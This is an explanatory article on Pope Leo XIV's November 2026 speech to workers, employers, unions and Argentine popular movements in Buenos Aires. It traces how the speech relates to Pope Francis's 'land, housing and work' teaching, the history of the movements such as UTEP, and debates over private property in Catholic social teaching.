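# Pope Leo XIV's November 2026 meeting with Argentine popular movements on land, housing, work and AI

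## The meeting in Buenos Aires and what the Pope said

On Monday 9 November 2026 Pope Leo XIV gave a speech about work at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina, in the Puerto Madero district of Buenos Aires. He spoke to workers, employers, trade unionists, academics and members of Argentina's popular movements. He argued that the economy should serve people and not the other way round, took up Pope Francis's demand for "land, housing and work", and warned that artificial intelligence and deregulated automation could put many jobs at risk.

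Leo XIV has led the Catholic Church since May 2025, when the cardinals elected him to succeed Francis. He was born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago and worked for many years in Peru as a missionary and later as a bishop. Francis was an Argentine and a former archbishop of Buenos Aires, his home city, and Leo referred to him several times when he spoke there.

The subject of the speech is also connected to Leo's name. Leo XIV (2025) told a gathering of popular movements at the Vatican that he chose it partly because of *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) that Leo XIII wrote during the industrial revolution. Historians usually date Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and Church teaching on economic and political life, from its publication in 1891. Leo XIV dated his own first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum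 novarum*. It is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, and he cited it more than once in Buenos Aires.

Popular movements are organisations formed by poor and informally employed people, including waste pickers, peasants and residents of informal settlements. The popular economy is the work that people outside regular employment create for themselves, often in cooperatives. Much of this work is informal, meaning it is done without registration, a contract or social security.

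The popular movements were only one of the groups in the hall. The Holy See's text, Leo XIV's *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (2026), titles the event "Meeting with the World of Work" (*Incontro con il mondo del lavoro*). Leo greeted workers and entrepreneurs first, then members of the unions and popular movements, then the university's teachers and staff. Some of the press described the audience more narrowly. The summary at the head of Famiglia Cristiana's *Papa Leone* (2026), an article in an Italian Catholic weekly, has him meeting "the popular movements in Argentina" and doesn't mention employers or unions. This is misleading, because Leo was speaking to people who sit on opposite sides of wage negotiations, and much of the speech makes more sense with that in mind.

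### The day and the people in the hall

Leo visited the university on the Monday, his second day in Argentina, during a trip through Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November. The day before, he had said in front of President Javier Milei that the economy must serve the person, according to InfoVaticana's *El Papa, ante empresarios y sindicatos en Argentina* (2026). A few hours before the much smaller university meeting, he celebrated a mass in the Palermo district for a crowd that Lejtman, in *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (2026), put at more than two million.

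Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) puts attendance at more than 700, while El Litoral's *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (2026) puts it at about 1,000. Lejtman reported for the news site Infobae that the John Paul II auditorium was full more than an hour before the Pope arrived. He described a mood of harmony close to that of a religious celebration, and said the whole hall at one point sang *Zamba para olvidarte*, a classic of Argentine folk music.

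The employers came from large, medium-sized and small companies. Representatives of the Union of Workers of the Popular Economy (UTEP) also attended, as did CONINAGRO, a confederation of agricultural cooperatives. The UTEP organises people such as waste pickers and street vendors much as a trade union organises employees.

The archbishop of Buenos Aires, Jorge García Cuerva, who is also the university's Grand Chancellor, briefly welcomed Leo and told him to feel at home. Dante Braida, the bishop of La Rioja, spoke next and described the gathering as one of people from the world of work, social movements and academic life. Lejtman calls Braida the president of the Argentine bishops' conference, but this appears to be a mistake. In his greeting, Leo thanked the archbishop and the president of the bishops' commission for social ministry for their welcome, which suggests that Braida holds this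 narrower post.

*León XIV* (2026), in the Rosario newspaper *El Ciudadano*, reports that members of cooperatives and popular movements then told the Pope about the difficulties the poorest face and what they had built in response. Some accounts concerned the *cartoneros*, who live by collecting cardboard and other reusable material from city rubbish. Others concerned the recovery of people with addictions, and women from indigenous communities who had organised collectively. Moreno's *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) mentions that a Guaraní teacher from Pichanal, in the northern province of Salta, also addressed the hall before Leo did. The Guaraní are an indigenous people of Argentina and its northern neighbours. Leo thanked the speakers and performers, and used the music to open his argument.

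### From creation to unemployment

*Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, describes the speech as a keynote on the Church's social teaching about work. The description is fair, because Leo went through the main principles of that teaching and connected each to something in working life today. The passages on AI and the popular movements were part of this broader survey.

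He began by describing work as a share in creation. Just as music lifts the soul to God, he said, work invites people to collaborate in what God has made. He drew on John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work, *Laborem exercens*, which teaches that people take part in the Creator's activity through their labour and in a sense carry it further. Leo concluded that work is not an instrument of conflict, because it builds up society through everyone's contribution. This had practical relevance for an audience that included both union leaders and company owners. He was rejecting the view that conflict is inherent to the workplace, though he did not deny that conflicts occur there.

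Leo then said that work today has to take account of the ecological crisis and the irresponsible use of the planet's resources, as well as the principles of economics. He drew on Francis's idea of "integral ecology", from the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, which treats care for nature and care for people as one problem. On this view, technical development has to respect the rhythms of nature and the limits of ecosystems. Quoting *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo added that progress is not real if it makes some people better off while it degrades ecosystems, shifts the burden onto the most vulnerable communities or endangers future generations. In the same passage, he said that where the rule of a few is the norm, work turns into exploitation and workers count only for their efficiency.

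Leo then turned to the dignity of the human person, which he called the first and most fundamental principle of Catholic social teaching. A person does the work, he said, and the work should help that person develop fully. The human being is therefore the author, centre and end of economic life, and "the economy must be at the service of the person". He admitted that this can sound theoretical, but said the idea has been central since Leo XIII, who wanted to promote concord between the two sides of industry. In that spirit, Leo XIV asked for a balance between economic principles, the outlook of employers and the needs of workers and their families.

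Leo called unemployment "an authentic drama" for those who suffer it, because people whom society deprives of work lose their income, suffer a grave wound to their dignity and can no longer contribute, and so slide into exclusion. InfoVaticana highlights his practical conclusion that access to employment should remain a priority of public policy and a criterion for judging any model of development. By that standard, a country is not developing well if its output grows while many of its people cannot find work.

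### Property, the common good and the employers

Leo said that the Church recognises and defends private ownership, but that this right always carries a "social mortgage", a phrase familiar from John Paul II. It means that the rest of humanity has a claim on what a person owns. The idea rests on the universal destination of goods, the teaching that the earth's goods are meant for everyone. Leo expressed this teaching by saying that people are custodians of a legacy they must share justly, not its absolute owners. Pokorowski, in *Las diez frases mas fuertes del discurso del Papa León XIV* (2026), also records a warning against avarice, which Leo, quoting Francis, called a disease of the heart.

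In Catholic usage, the common good is the set of social conditions that allow everyone to flourish. Leo said it requires people to get beyond "sterile individualism" and "corporatist utilitarianism", according to the extract in Diario Panorama's *El papa León XIV defendió la justicia social en la UCA* (2026). The second phrase seems to mean the habit of each organised group, whether a trade association or a union, seeking its own advantage and neglecting the good of the whole. Leo thought the State should not take on every responsibility, but should create the conditions in which families, workers and organisations can develop, and keep its power to regulate. Diario Junio saw a contrast between these principles and much of the Milei government's economic direction.

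Leo acknowledged that employers create wealth and jobs and take risks when they invest what they own. He called their vocation noble, provided it respects the social function of property and capital. But he warned that when profit becomes the only test of success, a company loses its humanity and turns into a "structure of sin" that produces exclusion. The term comes from Catholic moral theology and means an arrangement of institutions that leads people into wrongdoing or keeps harm going, even if no one in it intends any. Leo objected to making profit absolute, not to profit itself, and asked that a firm's success also be judged by what it adds to the common good.

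Leo presented Enrique Shaw, an Argentine businessman, as an employer who had already tried to live by the standard he set for employers. By Leo's account, Shaw discovered the Gospel through the Church's social teaching and helped found the Catholic University of Argentina. Shaw wanted industry to be a community of people who grow together, not merely a gear in production or a way to accumulate capital. The Church has declared him "Venerable", a step on the way to sainthood.

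### Unions and popular movements

Leo also attached conditions to his praise of unions, calling them "indispensable" when they defend people who have no voice and resist the treatment of labour as a commodity. El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), which carries the Vatican News report of the speech, quotes him as saying that unions should build bridges to workers in precarious or informal jobs and to those whom the formal system shuts out. The popular movements organise these people, some of whom were in the auditorium.

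Leo credited the movements with initiative, saying that waste pickers, peasants and artisans do not wait passively for the State's help but organise from below to find solutions for their communities. He described them as living expressions of an active subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies should support what smaller ones can do without absorbing it, and Leo applied it to big corporations as well as to the State. He also spoke up for work that is seldom noticed: housework, long days of farm labour, and unpaid childcare in the poorest neighbourhoods.

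Here he brought in the "three Ts" of land, housing and work (*tierra, techo, trabajo* in Spanish). The movements press for these, he said, and Francis had often described them as demands (*exigencias*) of social justice. In Catholic usage, social justice is the duty to organize institutions so that everyone can get what they need for a decent life.

Famiglia Cristiana's summary calls land, housing and work the "measure" (*misura*) of social justice rather than a demand of it, which changes the claim. A measure is used to judge how just a society is, whereas a demand is something owed, so a society that leaves people without land, housing or work has failed in a duty, however well it does in other respects. Leo did propose a measure elsewhere in the speech, but it was access to work alone. Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk* (2026) correctly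 reports that he urged governments to use access to work as a measure of economic progress. The Italian summary may have merged the two ideas.

The reports also differ on whose words these are. In El Litoral's report, Leo says in his own voice that land, housing and work are demands of social justice. In the longer extract that Pokorowski gives, Leo attributes that judgement to Francis. The difference matters little, since Leo plainly repeated the phrase to endorse it and had already adopted Francis's words when he met popular movements at the Vatican in October 2025. Still, the longer version is the better guide to what he said in Buenos Aires.

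### AI and the appeal against polarisation

Leo devoted only a few sentences to his warning about AI. He said that artificial intelligence and deregulated automation could put many jobs at risk and become a real threat to integral human development, the Church's term for the growth of the whole person and of every person. He wanted technology to remain subordinate to ethics and said that an algorithm cannot replace human discernment or the value of a worker's presence and effort. He also said that public authorities must prevent such harm from AI and automation. El Pregonero reports a related call for stable policies that favour full employment and social inclusion.

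Near the end, Leo said that Argentines must overcome "dialectical polarisation" to build a united country, by which he presumably meant politics in which each camp defines itself by its opposition to the other. He called instead for "social friendship", an expression Francis had often used. Leo had started from the point that work need not set people against each other, and here he extended it from the workplace to national life.

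He closed by giving his listeners the "task" of putting the principles of Catholic social teaching into practice. He named human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods, solidarity and subsidiarity. He said that with these principles they could build "the civilisation of love" together, and that their work would bear fruit that lasts into eternal life.

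## Popular movements and the Church, from Francis to Leo

The popular movements that Leo praised in Buenos Aires had been in contact with popes for twelve years. Francis first invited them to the Vatican in October 2014 and stayed in touch with them until a few months before his death in April 2025. Leo received them at the Vatican that October. Commentators disagree about whether his words in Argentina continued Francis's policy or corrected it.

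### How a movement differs from a union, a charity or a party

Working people form popular movements, like trade unions, to improve their own conditions. A union bargains with its members' employers, but a waste picker or street vendor usually has no employer. Their income depends on what scrap dealers pay and whether the police let them trade, so the movements negotiate mainly with city councils and ministries. In his *Address of Pope Francis to the Participants in the World Meeting* (2014), Francis said his audience included waste collectors, pedlars, seamstresses, fishermen, miners, builders, and workers from firms that had once been abandoned. He spoke of people who had no labour rights and no chance to unionise.

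Members of a popular movement are themselves short of work, land or housing, whereas a charity's donors and staff mostly help other people. The members who cook in a neighbourhood kitchen, for example, also eat there.

Political parties seek office, while movements seek particular things from whoever holds it, such as title to a plot of land or a contract to collect recycling. This last distinction is the weakest of the three in Argentina, where several movement leaders have stood for election or taken government posts.

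### The waste pickers and UTEP

Tens of thousands of people in and around Buenos Aires began collecting cardboard, bottles and metal from the streets when unemployment rose in the late 1990s and the economy collapsed in 2001. This was illegal because a city ordinance from the last military dictatorship reserved rubbish for official collectors. In 2002 the city legislature lifted the ban and recognised the *cartoneros* as part of the refuse system. Most still worked alone and sold their load each night to a middleman who set the price.

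Waste pickers and the activist Juan Grabois founded the Movement of Excluded Workers (MTE) in those years, and it organised the pickers into cooperatives. Members collect along agreed routes, sort the material in a shared plant and sell it in bulk, which gets them a better price than they could get alone. Buyers include large companies such as the dairy multinational Danone, which has bought recovered material for its yoghurt pots. The city supports the cooperatives with transport, equipment and a monthly payment to members, on the grounds that keeping waste out of landfill is a public service. Some cooperatives also opened nurseries so that parents did not have to take children on their evening rounds.

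Jorge Bergoglio knew people in the popular movements before he became Pope Francis. As archbishop of Buenos Aires, he said open-air masses for waste pickers and victims of forced labour in the square outside Constitución, one of the city's main railway stations. When he took office in Rome in March 2013, the waste picker Sergio Sánchez was among his guests.

In 2011 the MTE and other organisations formed a confederation for the whole popular economy. The Labour Ministry gave it a special "social" registration in 2015, which fell short of the legal status of a recognised union. In December 2019 further movements joined, and it became the Union of Workers of the Popular Economy (UTEP). UTEP organises waste pickers, street vendors, small farmers, garment workers in home workshops, builders in informal settlements and the women who run community kitchens. Its founders chose the word "union" because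 they argue that these people are workers with a trade, rather than unemployed people waiting for a job, and should have the same protections as other workers.

UTEP and its predecessor have dealt with the State by protesting and negotiating at the same time. In August 2016 they marched through Buenos Aires for "land, housing and work", and by December Congress had passed a social emergency law. The law created a wage supplement for workers in the popular economy and an official register of them. In 2018 Congress passed a second law, which aimed to give residents of more than 4,000 informal settlements title to their homes. It was based on a survey of settlements that the movements had helped to carry out. Both laws passed under President Mauricio Macri, a centre-right businessman whom most of the movements opposed.

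### What Francis said to them, 2014 to 2024

The first World Meeting of Popular Movements took place from 27 to 29 October 2014. The Vatican's *Udienza ai partecipanti all'Incontro Mondiale dei Movimenti Popolari* (2014) names the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, a Vatican department, as the organiser, working with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences and the leaders of various movements. The meeting also gave the movements some influence on Church teaching. Francis thanked a peasants' federation and the federation of *cartoneros* for a letter on ecology, and promised that their concerns would have a place in the encyclical he was writing, *Laudato si'*.

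In the 2014 address, Francis called land, housing and work "sacred rights" and said this was nothing unusual because it was already the Church's social teaching. He remarked that some people called the Pope a communist when he talked about such things. In support, he cited the official compendium of that teaching, which holds that agrarian reform is a moral obligation in some countries. He also said that every worker, "within the formal system of salaried employment or outside it", should have decent pay, social security and a pension. This matters a great deal to a body like UTEP, because in most countries those protections come with an employment contract, which its members do not have.

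Francis also thought the movements mattered because the poor do not only suffer injustice but fight it, and no longer wait passively for charities or welfare schemes. Such help, he said, often never comes, and when it does it tends to "anaesthetize or to domesticate" its recipients. He wanted the movements to bring new life to democracy by taking part in it directly, at the local, national and international levels. But he advised them against setting up rigid structures, and said attempts to absorb or control them would be even worse.

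The second meeting took place in July 2015 in Santa Cruz, Bolivia. Francis set the movements three tasks: to put the economy at the service of peoples, to unite peoples in peace and justice, and to defend the earth. He also asked forgiveness for the Church's offences against indigenous peoples during the conquest of the Americas. The main addition to his social argument, in the widely copied extract *I would like, all the same, to propose three great tasks*, was that the universal destination of goods is "a reality prior to private property" and that Christians are commanded to give the poor what belongs to them by right. He also said that welfare programmes for emergencies are only temporary responses and can't replace inclusion through worthy and creative work. The extract shows that he doubted welfare because he thought handouts gave the poor too little, not because he wanted a smaller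 State.

Francis received the movements in Rome again on 5 November 2016, at the end of their third meeting. The Vatican's *To Popular Movements* (2016) counts five thousand participants and summarises the speech as a call to be "sowers of change" and to resist confinement. Francis said that governments confine movements by tolerating them when they run a kitchen or a cooperative but objecting once the same people question economic policy. He criticised social policy made *for* the poor and never *with* them. He also said that tyrannies feed on fear, and that fear leads citizens to build walls against outsiders. He warned the movements themselves that people who love money, fine houses and expensive cars should stay out of politics and out of popular movements.

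Francis wrote the Easter letter of April 2020 in the first weeks of the pandemic, when lockdowns had stopped street vendors, waste pickers and other informal workers from earning anything. He compared them to an invisible army and wrote that market solutions do not reach the edges of society, where the State's protection is hardly visible either. The letter's new element was a concrete policy, a universal basic wage for workers without formal rights.

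In a video message for the fourth meeting, in October 2021, Francis moved from general criticism to a list of requests, each addressed "in the name of God" to a specific kind of institution. He asked drug companies to release their patents, lenders to cancel the debts of poor countries and arms makers to stop production. He asked the big technology companies to stop exploiting human weakness for profit and to deal with hate speech and false news. Technology thus entered the dialogue with the movements before Leo's election, though the focus was more on what people see on their screens than on their jobs.

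Francis gave his last major speech to the movements in Rome on 20 September 2024, to mark the tenth anniversary of their first meeting. By then President Javier Milei had been in power in Argentina for nine months. Without naming him, Francis described police putting down a protest by people asking for their rights, and said that the government had paid for pepper spray instead of social justice. He called for higher taxes on the very rich and repeated his case for a basic income, now citing automation and artificial intelligence among his reasons. It was the speech in which he came closest to intervening in his own country's politics. He never went back to Argentina as pope, and Gestión's *León XIV pide para Argentina las "tres T" de justicia social* (2026) notes that the country had gone almost forty years without a papal visit when Leo arrived.

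### Leo's record before Buenos Aires

Leo signed his first major document, *Dilexi te*, on 4 October 2025. It is an apostolic exhortation (a papal text that ranks below an encyclical) on love for the poor. In a short passage on popular movements, Leo writes that people have often viewed them with suspicion and even persecuted them. The passage draws heavily on Francis, repeating his 2014 definition of solidarity as a fight against the structural causes of poverty and his 2016 complaint about policy made for the poor and never with them. Leo adds that Church institutions, too, should listen to the movements.

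*Dilexi te* is limited evidence of Leo's own views, though, because Francis began it and Leo completed the draft. Another line from it, that the most important help for a poor person is help in getting a good job, hints at where Leo's interest would go. The line opens Opus Dei's *10 frasi di papa Leone XIV sul lavoro* (2025), a collection of his sayings about work, and it concerns employers at least as much as movements.

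The better evidence is the speech Leo gave on 23 October 2025, when the movements held their fifth world meeting in Rome. They had walked to the Vatican from Spin Time, an occupied building used as a social centre. In his *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the World Meeting* (2025), Leo repeated that land, housing and work are sacred rights, said they were worth fighting for, and told his listeners "I am with you". He also called them "social poets", as Francis had.

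The title *Rerum novarum* means "of new things", and Leo argued that the urgent new thing today, seen from the periphery, is exclusion. By the periphery he meant the places and people that the powerful neglect. People usually take today's new things to be artificial intelligence and robots, which Leo called a view from the centre. Someone with a secure income and a comfortable house regards the demand for housing as settled long ago, and so thinks of driverless cars and cryptocurrency when asked what is new. Leo pointed out that Leo XIII had also concentrated on the situation of the workers in 1891, rather than on industrial technology.

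He then described how technology harms the poor. They now carry phones, social networks and even AI in their pockets, he said, but still lack food, land and decent work. Social media show poor young people a level of consumption they can never reach, and designers build gambling platforms to be addictive. The devices need coltan and lithium. Coltan extraction in the Democratic Republic of Congo relies on paramilitary violence and child labour, and great powers and corporations compete for lithium to the detriment of poor states. He concluded that everyone should be involved in managing new technology, not only political, scientific or academic elites.

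In Rome, Leo listed work among the areas of life that new technologies affect, but he did not tell the movements that machines would take their jobs. The Buenos Aires warning about automation and employment went beyond what he had said there. It also suits the later audience better, because unionized office and factory workers may well fear automation, while a *cartonero* without a contract has more immediate worries.

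In the Rome speech, Leo XIV also gave the movements a large historical role. Leo XIII had complained that nothing had replaced the old workers' guilds. Leo XIV saw a similar gap today, because the unions of the twentieth century represent a shrinking share of workers. In his view, unions, employers' associations, states and international organisations all seem unable to deal with the problem. He asked the movements to help fill the gap, alongside governments and others, and compared the Church's duty to accompany them with its past work training union leaders.

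### Continuity or correction

Cabot (2026), in *Del pueblo fiel al bien común*, an article in the Buenos Aires daily La Nación, examines what Leo inherits from Francis and what he "corrects". Cabot argues that *Magnifica humanitas* keeps Francis's social vocabulary, including the poor and the three demands, but shifts the emphasis from "the faithful people" to the common good. "The faithful people" is an expression from a current of Argentine theology that shaped Francis and treats ordinary believers, above all the poor, as a people with a shared faith and history who can act together. The idea of the common good starts from the whole of society, to which employers and professionals belong as fully as the poor.

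La Nación published the article on 8 November, the day before Leo spoke at the university, so it is a judgement on the encyclical, not the speech. Two days later McLellan (2026), in *In Francis' hometown, Pope Leo builds on late pope's social justice message*, described what Leo had done in the city as building on Francis and echoing themes he had raised himself since his election. The movements heard it the same way. Montiel (2026), in *El legado de Francisco*, reports that their representatives in the hall celebrated how firmly Leo backed them. They had an obvious interest in that reading, but the texts mostly support it.

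Leo's vocabulary is certainly Francis's. Bastante, in *León XIV reivindica, ante los Movimientos Populares, las tres 'T'*, counts about a dozen references to Francis in the speech. Leo again endorsed land, housing and work. He called them demands this time, where in Rome he had called them sacred rights, but nothing suggests he meant to retreat from that position.

Leo praised movements that do not wait passively for the State's help. Francis had said almost the same to the first world meeting in 2014, in harsher terms, because he thought welfare could tame people. Leo also tied his praise to subsidiarity, which gives the State duties too. This is the passage most likely to seem new to readers, especially in Milei's Argentina, where it could be taken as a rebuke to people on benefits, but Francis's earlier remarks make it hard to read as a turn towards the free market.

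Francis and Leo are more likely to differ in how they treat employers. Francis told the movements that the world economy had put money in the place of God, and his speeches to them rarely mentioned employers except as people who might throw workers away. Leo called employers' vocation noble, and he had been building ties with them for some time. Three weeks after he received the movements in 2025, he sent a greeting to Argentina's industrialists, *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), in which he wrote that business can and must be an engine of inclusion when it aims at the common good. In September 2026, *León XIV reclama una responsabilidad compartida* (Canales, 2026) reported a further appeal by Leo for negotiation and shared responsibility, so that progress would protect the weakest.

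Francis had already called business a "noble vocation" in *Laudato si'* and elsewhere. At a steelworks in Genoa in 2017 he answered questions from a businessman, a union representative, a worker and an unemployed woman, and told them that a good economy needs good entrepreneurs. The programme in Buenos Aires was similar. Perfil's *Empleo, salarios y dignidad* (2026) lists a businessman and a waste picker among those who spoke before Leo. Much of the apparent contrast between the two popes comes from comparing speeches Francis gave to the movements with one Leo gave to a mixed audience. A fairer comparison is between Francis's 2014 address and Leo's of October 2025, which are very close.

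The remaining difference between Francis and Leo is in how they talk about conflict. Francis urged the movements to "carry on your struggle", though he also wanted them to resolve tensions at a higher level of unity. Leo, too, spoke of "just struggles" in Rome. His Buenos Aires speech, reproduced in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026), starts from concord instead and presents the movements as one contributor to a common project, alongside unions and firms. Francis often saw them as the people who would bring about change.

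Leo's view of unions also shifted, between two of his own speeches. In Rome he doubted that unions could cope with exclusion, and in Buenos Aires he called them indispensable. The two statements are compatible, since an institution can be both necessary and too weak for its task, but a union leader who heard only the second would have had a more favorable impression of the Pope's view.

Leo did not withdraw or contradict anything Francis had said about the movements, so "correction" is too strong a word for the speech. Cabot's milder phrase, a change in the centre of gravity, is defensible because Leo asks more often than Francis did what each group owes to the whole, and he asks it of the poor's organisations as well as of the rich. Leo also had a reason for not simply quoting his predecessors. *Magnifica humanitas* says that the Church cannot limit itself to repeating Leo XIII's teachings,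 and describes the Church's social doctrine as a living body of thought. The same presumably applies to Francis's teachings.

### Partisanship and public money

Critics in Argentina have long said the movements are a branch of Peronism, the country's largest political tradition, and live on public money. A good deal of evidence supports the first charge. Grabois competed for the Peronist presidential nomination in 2023 and won a seat in Congress on a Peronist list in 2025. Emilio Pérsico, a leader of the Evita Movement, one of UTEP's main components, was a senior official in the Social Development Ministry under President Alberto Fernández from 2019. His office ran Potenciar Trabajo, a programme that paid half the minimum wage to more than a million people, many of them members of movements like his.

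Francis made Grabois an adviser to the Vatican's justice and peace department in 2016. Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia and a former leader of its coca growers, took part in the 2014 meeting and hosted the 2015 meeting in Santa Cruz. Opponents of Peronism concluded that Francis was lending the Church's authority to one side.

The objection about money concerns both dependence and abuse. People who received Potenciar Trabajo had to work or study in return, and the movements often certified that they had done so. This gave local organisers power over their neighbours' income. Milei's government said that some organisers used this power to force people to attend marches, and in December 2023 it opened a telephone line for complaints. Prosecutors brought such charges against leaders of the Polo Obrero, a Trotskyist organisation that does not belong to UTEP. In 2024 the government replaced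 Potenciar Trabajo with smaller programmes and ended the organisations' role as intermediaries.

The movements reply that most of this money pays for work. A cooperative that sorts a city's recycling provides a service, they say, so paying it is no more a handout than paying a private contractor for the same work. They argue that the wage supplement was the only pay community kitchen cooks received for a job the State would otherwise have had to do. On politics, they point to the laws of 2016 and 2018, which they negotiated with a president they had marched against. They add that unions and business chambers also have political allies, and that few people think this disqualifies them.

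The argument about work is persuasive for the waste pickers, whose output can be weighed and sold. It is weaker for programmes where the work was loosely defined and the people who certified it also organised marches. It also does not answer the objection to Pérsico's position, which was a clear conflict of interest however hard the recipients worked. The evidence on partisanship is mixed too. The leaders are mostly Peronists, but their organisations have won some of their largest gains from other governments.

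Both popes answered the charge of dependence by describing the movements as people who act for themselves. That describes the movements at their best, and critics can hold them to it. Francis seems to have seen that they could fall short when he warned them against being co-opted and against leaders who love money. Milei's cuts then tested their independence. UTEP lost much of its access to public funds in 2024 but was still active enough to send representatives to meet the Pope in November 2026.

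Perfil's *Movimientos populares, sindicalistas y académicos llamaron a transformar el mensaje de León* (2026) reports that, a week after the speech, Alejandro Gramajo of UTEP signed a joint call to turn Leo's message into concrete action. The other signatories, some of them unexpected partners for UTEP, included Cristian Jerónimo of the CGT, Argentina's main union federation; the agribusiness entrepreneur Gustavo Grobocopatel; Alejandro Gorodisch of the pharmacy chain Farmacity; and Agustín Salvia, who studies poverty at the Catholic University.

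## Land, housing and work as demands of social justice

In Buenos Aires, Leo called land, housing and work demands of social justice but did not explain what each would involve. Francis had explained this in October 2014, at the first world meeting of popular movements.

### What each demand asks for

Francis used "land" to mean access to land for the people who farm it, not a plot for every citizen. He told the movements that land and water grabbing, deforestation and unsuitable pesticides were driving small farmers out, and that their way of life could disappear. He connected this with hunger, which he blamed partly on financial speculation in food. He endorsed agrarian reform but did not say how much land should be transferred or on what terms. In *Laudato si'*, the following year, he quoted the bishops of Paraguay, who hold that every peasant has a natural right to a reasonable allotment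 of land. The bishops added that owning land is not enough without credit, insurance, training and access to markets.

In Argentina's 2018 agricultural census, about 1% of farms held more than a third of the farmland, while the smallest 55% held about 2%. Many of the largest farms are sheep ranches in dry Patagonia, where land is worth far less per hectare than on the Pampas, so ownership is probably less unequal by value than by area.

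On housing, Francis asked for a home for every family, in a neighbourhood with sewers, light, gas, paved roads, schools and clinics. He also asked for secure tenancy, so renting could meet his demand as long as the family cannot be evicted at will. He condemned the bulldozing of poor settlements and projects that only prettify them. Argentina's national register of "popular neighbourhoods" listed 6,467 informal settlements at the end of 2023, with about five million residents, or more than one in ten Argentines. A settlement qualifies if at least eight families live there, most of them have no title to the land, and they lack regular access to at least two basic services, such as running water and sewerage.

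The demand for work covers both people who have no work and people who work without rights. Francis denied that youth unemployment and informal work are inevitable, and called them the result of a social choice to put profit above people. Lejtman reports that Leo also wanted safeguards for those outside the formal labour market. About 43% of employed Argentines worked informally in 2025, according to the national statistics institute. For them, the demand is mostly about pay, social security and a pension.

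### The argument behind the demands

Neither pope set out a formal argument from Catholic teaching to the three demands, but their texts contain one:

1. God meant the goods of the earth for everyone.
2. Private property is legitimate, but it carries a "social mortgage".
3. A person without land, a home or work is shut out of those goods.
4. People must change institutions that shut others out of goods meant for them.
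5. So a society in which many people lack land, housing or work must change the institutions that keep them without.

The idea that the earth's goods are for everyone has moved from the margin of papal teaching to its centre. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII accepted that God gave the earth to the whole human race, but he raised the point mainly to answer the socialists. He argued that it did not rule out private ownership, because God had assigned no part of the earth to anyone in particular and had left people to settle the boundaries. John Paul II (1987) called the idea the characteristic principle of Christian social doctrine in *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, an encyclical on development. Francis (2020) gave it priority over other rights in *Fratelli tutti*, his encyclical on fraternity. Leo XIV extends it to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data in *Magnifica humanitas*.

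Leo XIII also defended private property. He argued that when a worker saves part of his wages and buys a field, the field is his wages in another form, and nobody may take it from him. He held that people need lasting possessions because, unlike animals, they plan for the future, and that whoever cultivates wild soil leaves a mark on it that cannot be separated from the land. But he distinguished the right to own property from the right to use it as one likes, and described the rich as stewards of God's gifts.

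John Paul II compared this limit to a mortgage. In *Centesimus annus* (1991), he traced his teaching on the subject to his 1979 address to the Latin American bishops at Puebla, Mexico. He also quoted the Second Vatican Council's view that property is an extension of human freedom.

The link between property and exclusion comes from a seldom-quoted passage in *Rerum novarum*. Leo XIII argued that the earth could still serve everyone after private owners had divided it up, because people without land contribute their labour and live on what it earns them. His defence of private property therefore depends on the landless being able to find paid work. Where they cannot, they have grounds for complaint by his own reasoning. In October 2025, Leo XIV observed that the words "unemployment" and "exclusion" do not appear in *Rerum novarum*, because the problem in 1891 was how employers treated their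 workers.

Leo XIII also outlined a duty to change institutions. He wrote that rulers should ensure that laws and institutions produce public well-being, and that public authority must step in when a class suffers harm that nothing else can prevent. John Paul II added the idea of "structures of sin". Leo XIV, in *Magnifica humanitas*, writes that justice concerns how people design and organise the structures of society as well as how individuals behave.

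The step from exclusion to institutional change is the weakest because it also assumes that the institutions in question cause the exclusion and that some workable alternative would do better. People can be out of work because of inflation, a drought or a fall in export prices, and a badly designed reform can leave them worse off. The popes often blame institutions but rarely show that they are the cause in a particular country. The argument supports a duty to look for better arrangements but doesn't establish which ones are better.

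### Did Francis demote private property?

Critics have concentrated on how Francis ranked the right to property. In *Fratelli tutti* he called it a "secondary natural right", derived from the universal destination of goods, and wrote that Christian tradition had never recognised it as "absolute or inviolable". *Pope Francis’s Latest Attack on Property*, published by an American libertarian institute on Mises Wire, accuses him of departing from earlier popes and ignoring economics. *Calling private property a secondary right assists regimes*, on the conservative Catholic site The Daily Compass, argues that a natural right must be primary, though not absolute. *Theologians Say Tradition Backs Pope’s Teaching on Private Property in Fratelli Tutti*, in the National Catholic Register, cites theologians who see no break. Even *Where property rights are insecure, it is the poor who suffer most*,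 from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, accepts that his statements fit the tradition, though it suggests he chose his emphasis to send a message.

Part of this dispute is about the word "secondary". Rhonheimer (2021), in *The Universal Destination of Goods and Private Property*, asks what the older tradition meant by it. In medieval philosophy, a secondary principle of natural law was one that people derive from a more basic principle and the facts of human life. Such a principle can still be very firm. For instance, if people quarrel over common fields and neglect them, there is good reason to divide the fields, and that reason holds wherever people behave this way.

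But the critics are right that one of Francis's claims can't be literally true. He said the tradition *never* saw property as inviolable, yet Leo XIII wrote that anyone who wants to help the masses must start from "the inviolability of private property". Leo XIII was rejecting a plan to abolish private ownership, and he also put obligations on owners, so the two popes are closer than the wording suggests. Kammer (2018) describes a gradual change, which fits the texts better than a sudden break or perfect continuity. Popes first urged owners to share their surplus, and later taught that states must make property serve the common good, even by appropriating it.

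### Charity, equality and legal rights

The term "social justice" is older than *Rerum novarum*, but Leo XIII did not use it there. Historians usually credit it to Luigi Taparelli, an Italian Jesuit writing in the 1840s, and Pius XI made it standard in papal teaching on the economy in 1931. In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV defines a just social order as one in which everyone, especially the weakest, can live with dignity.

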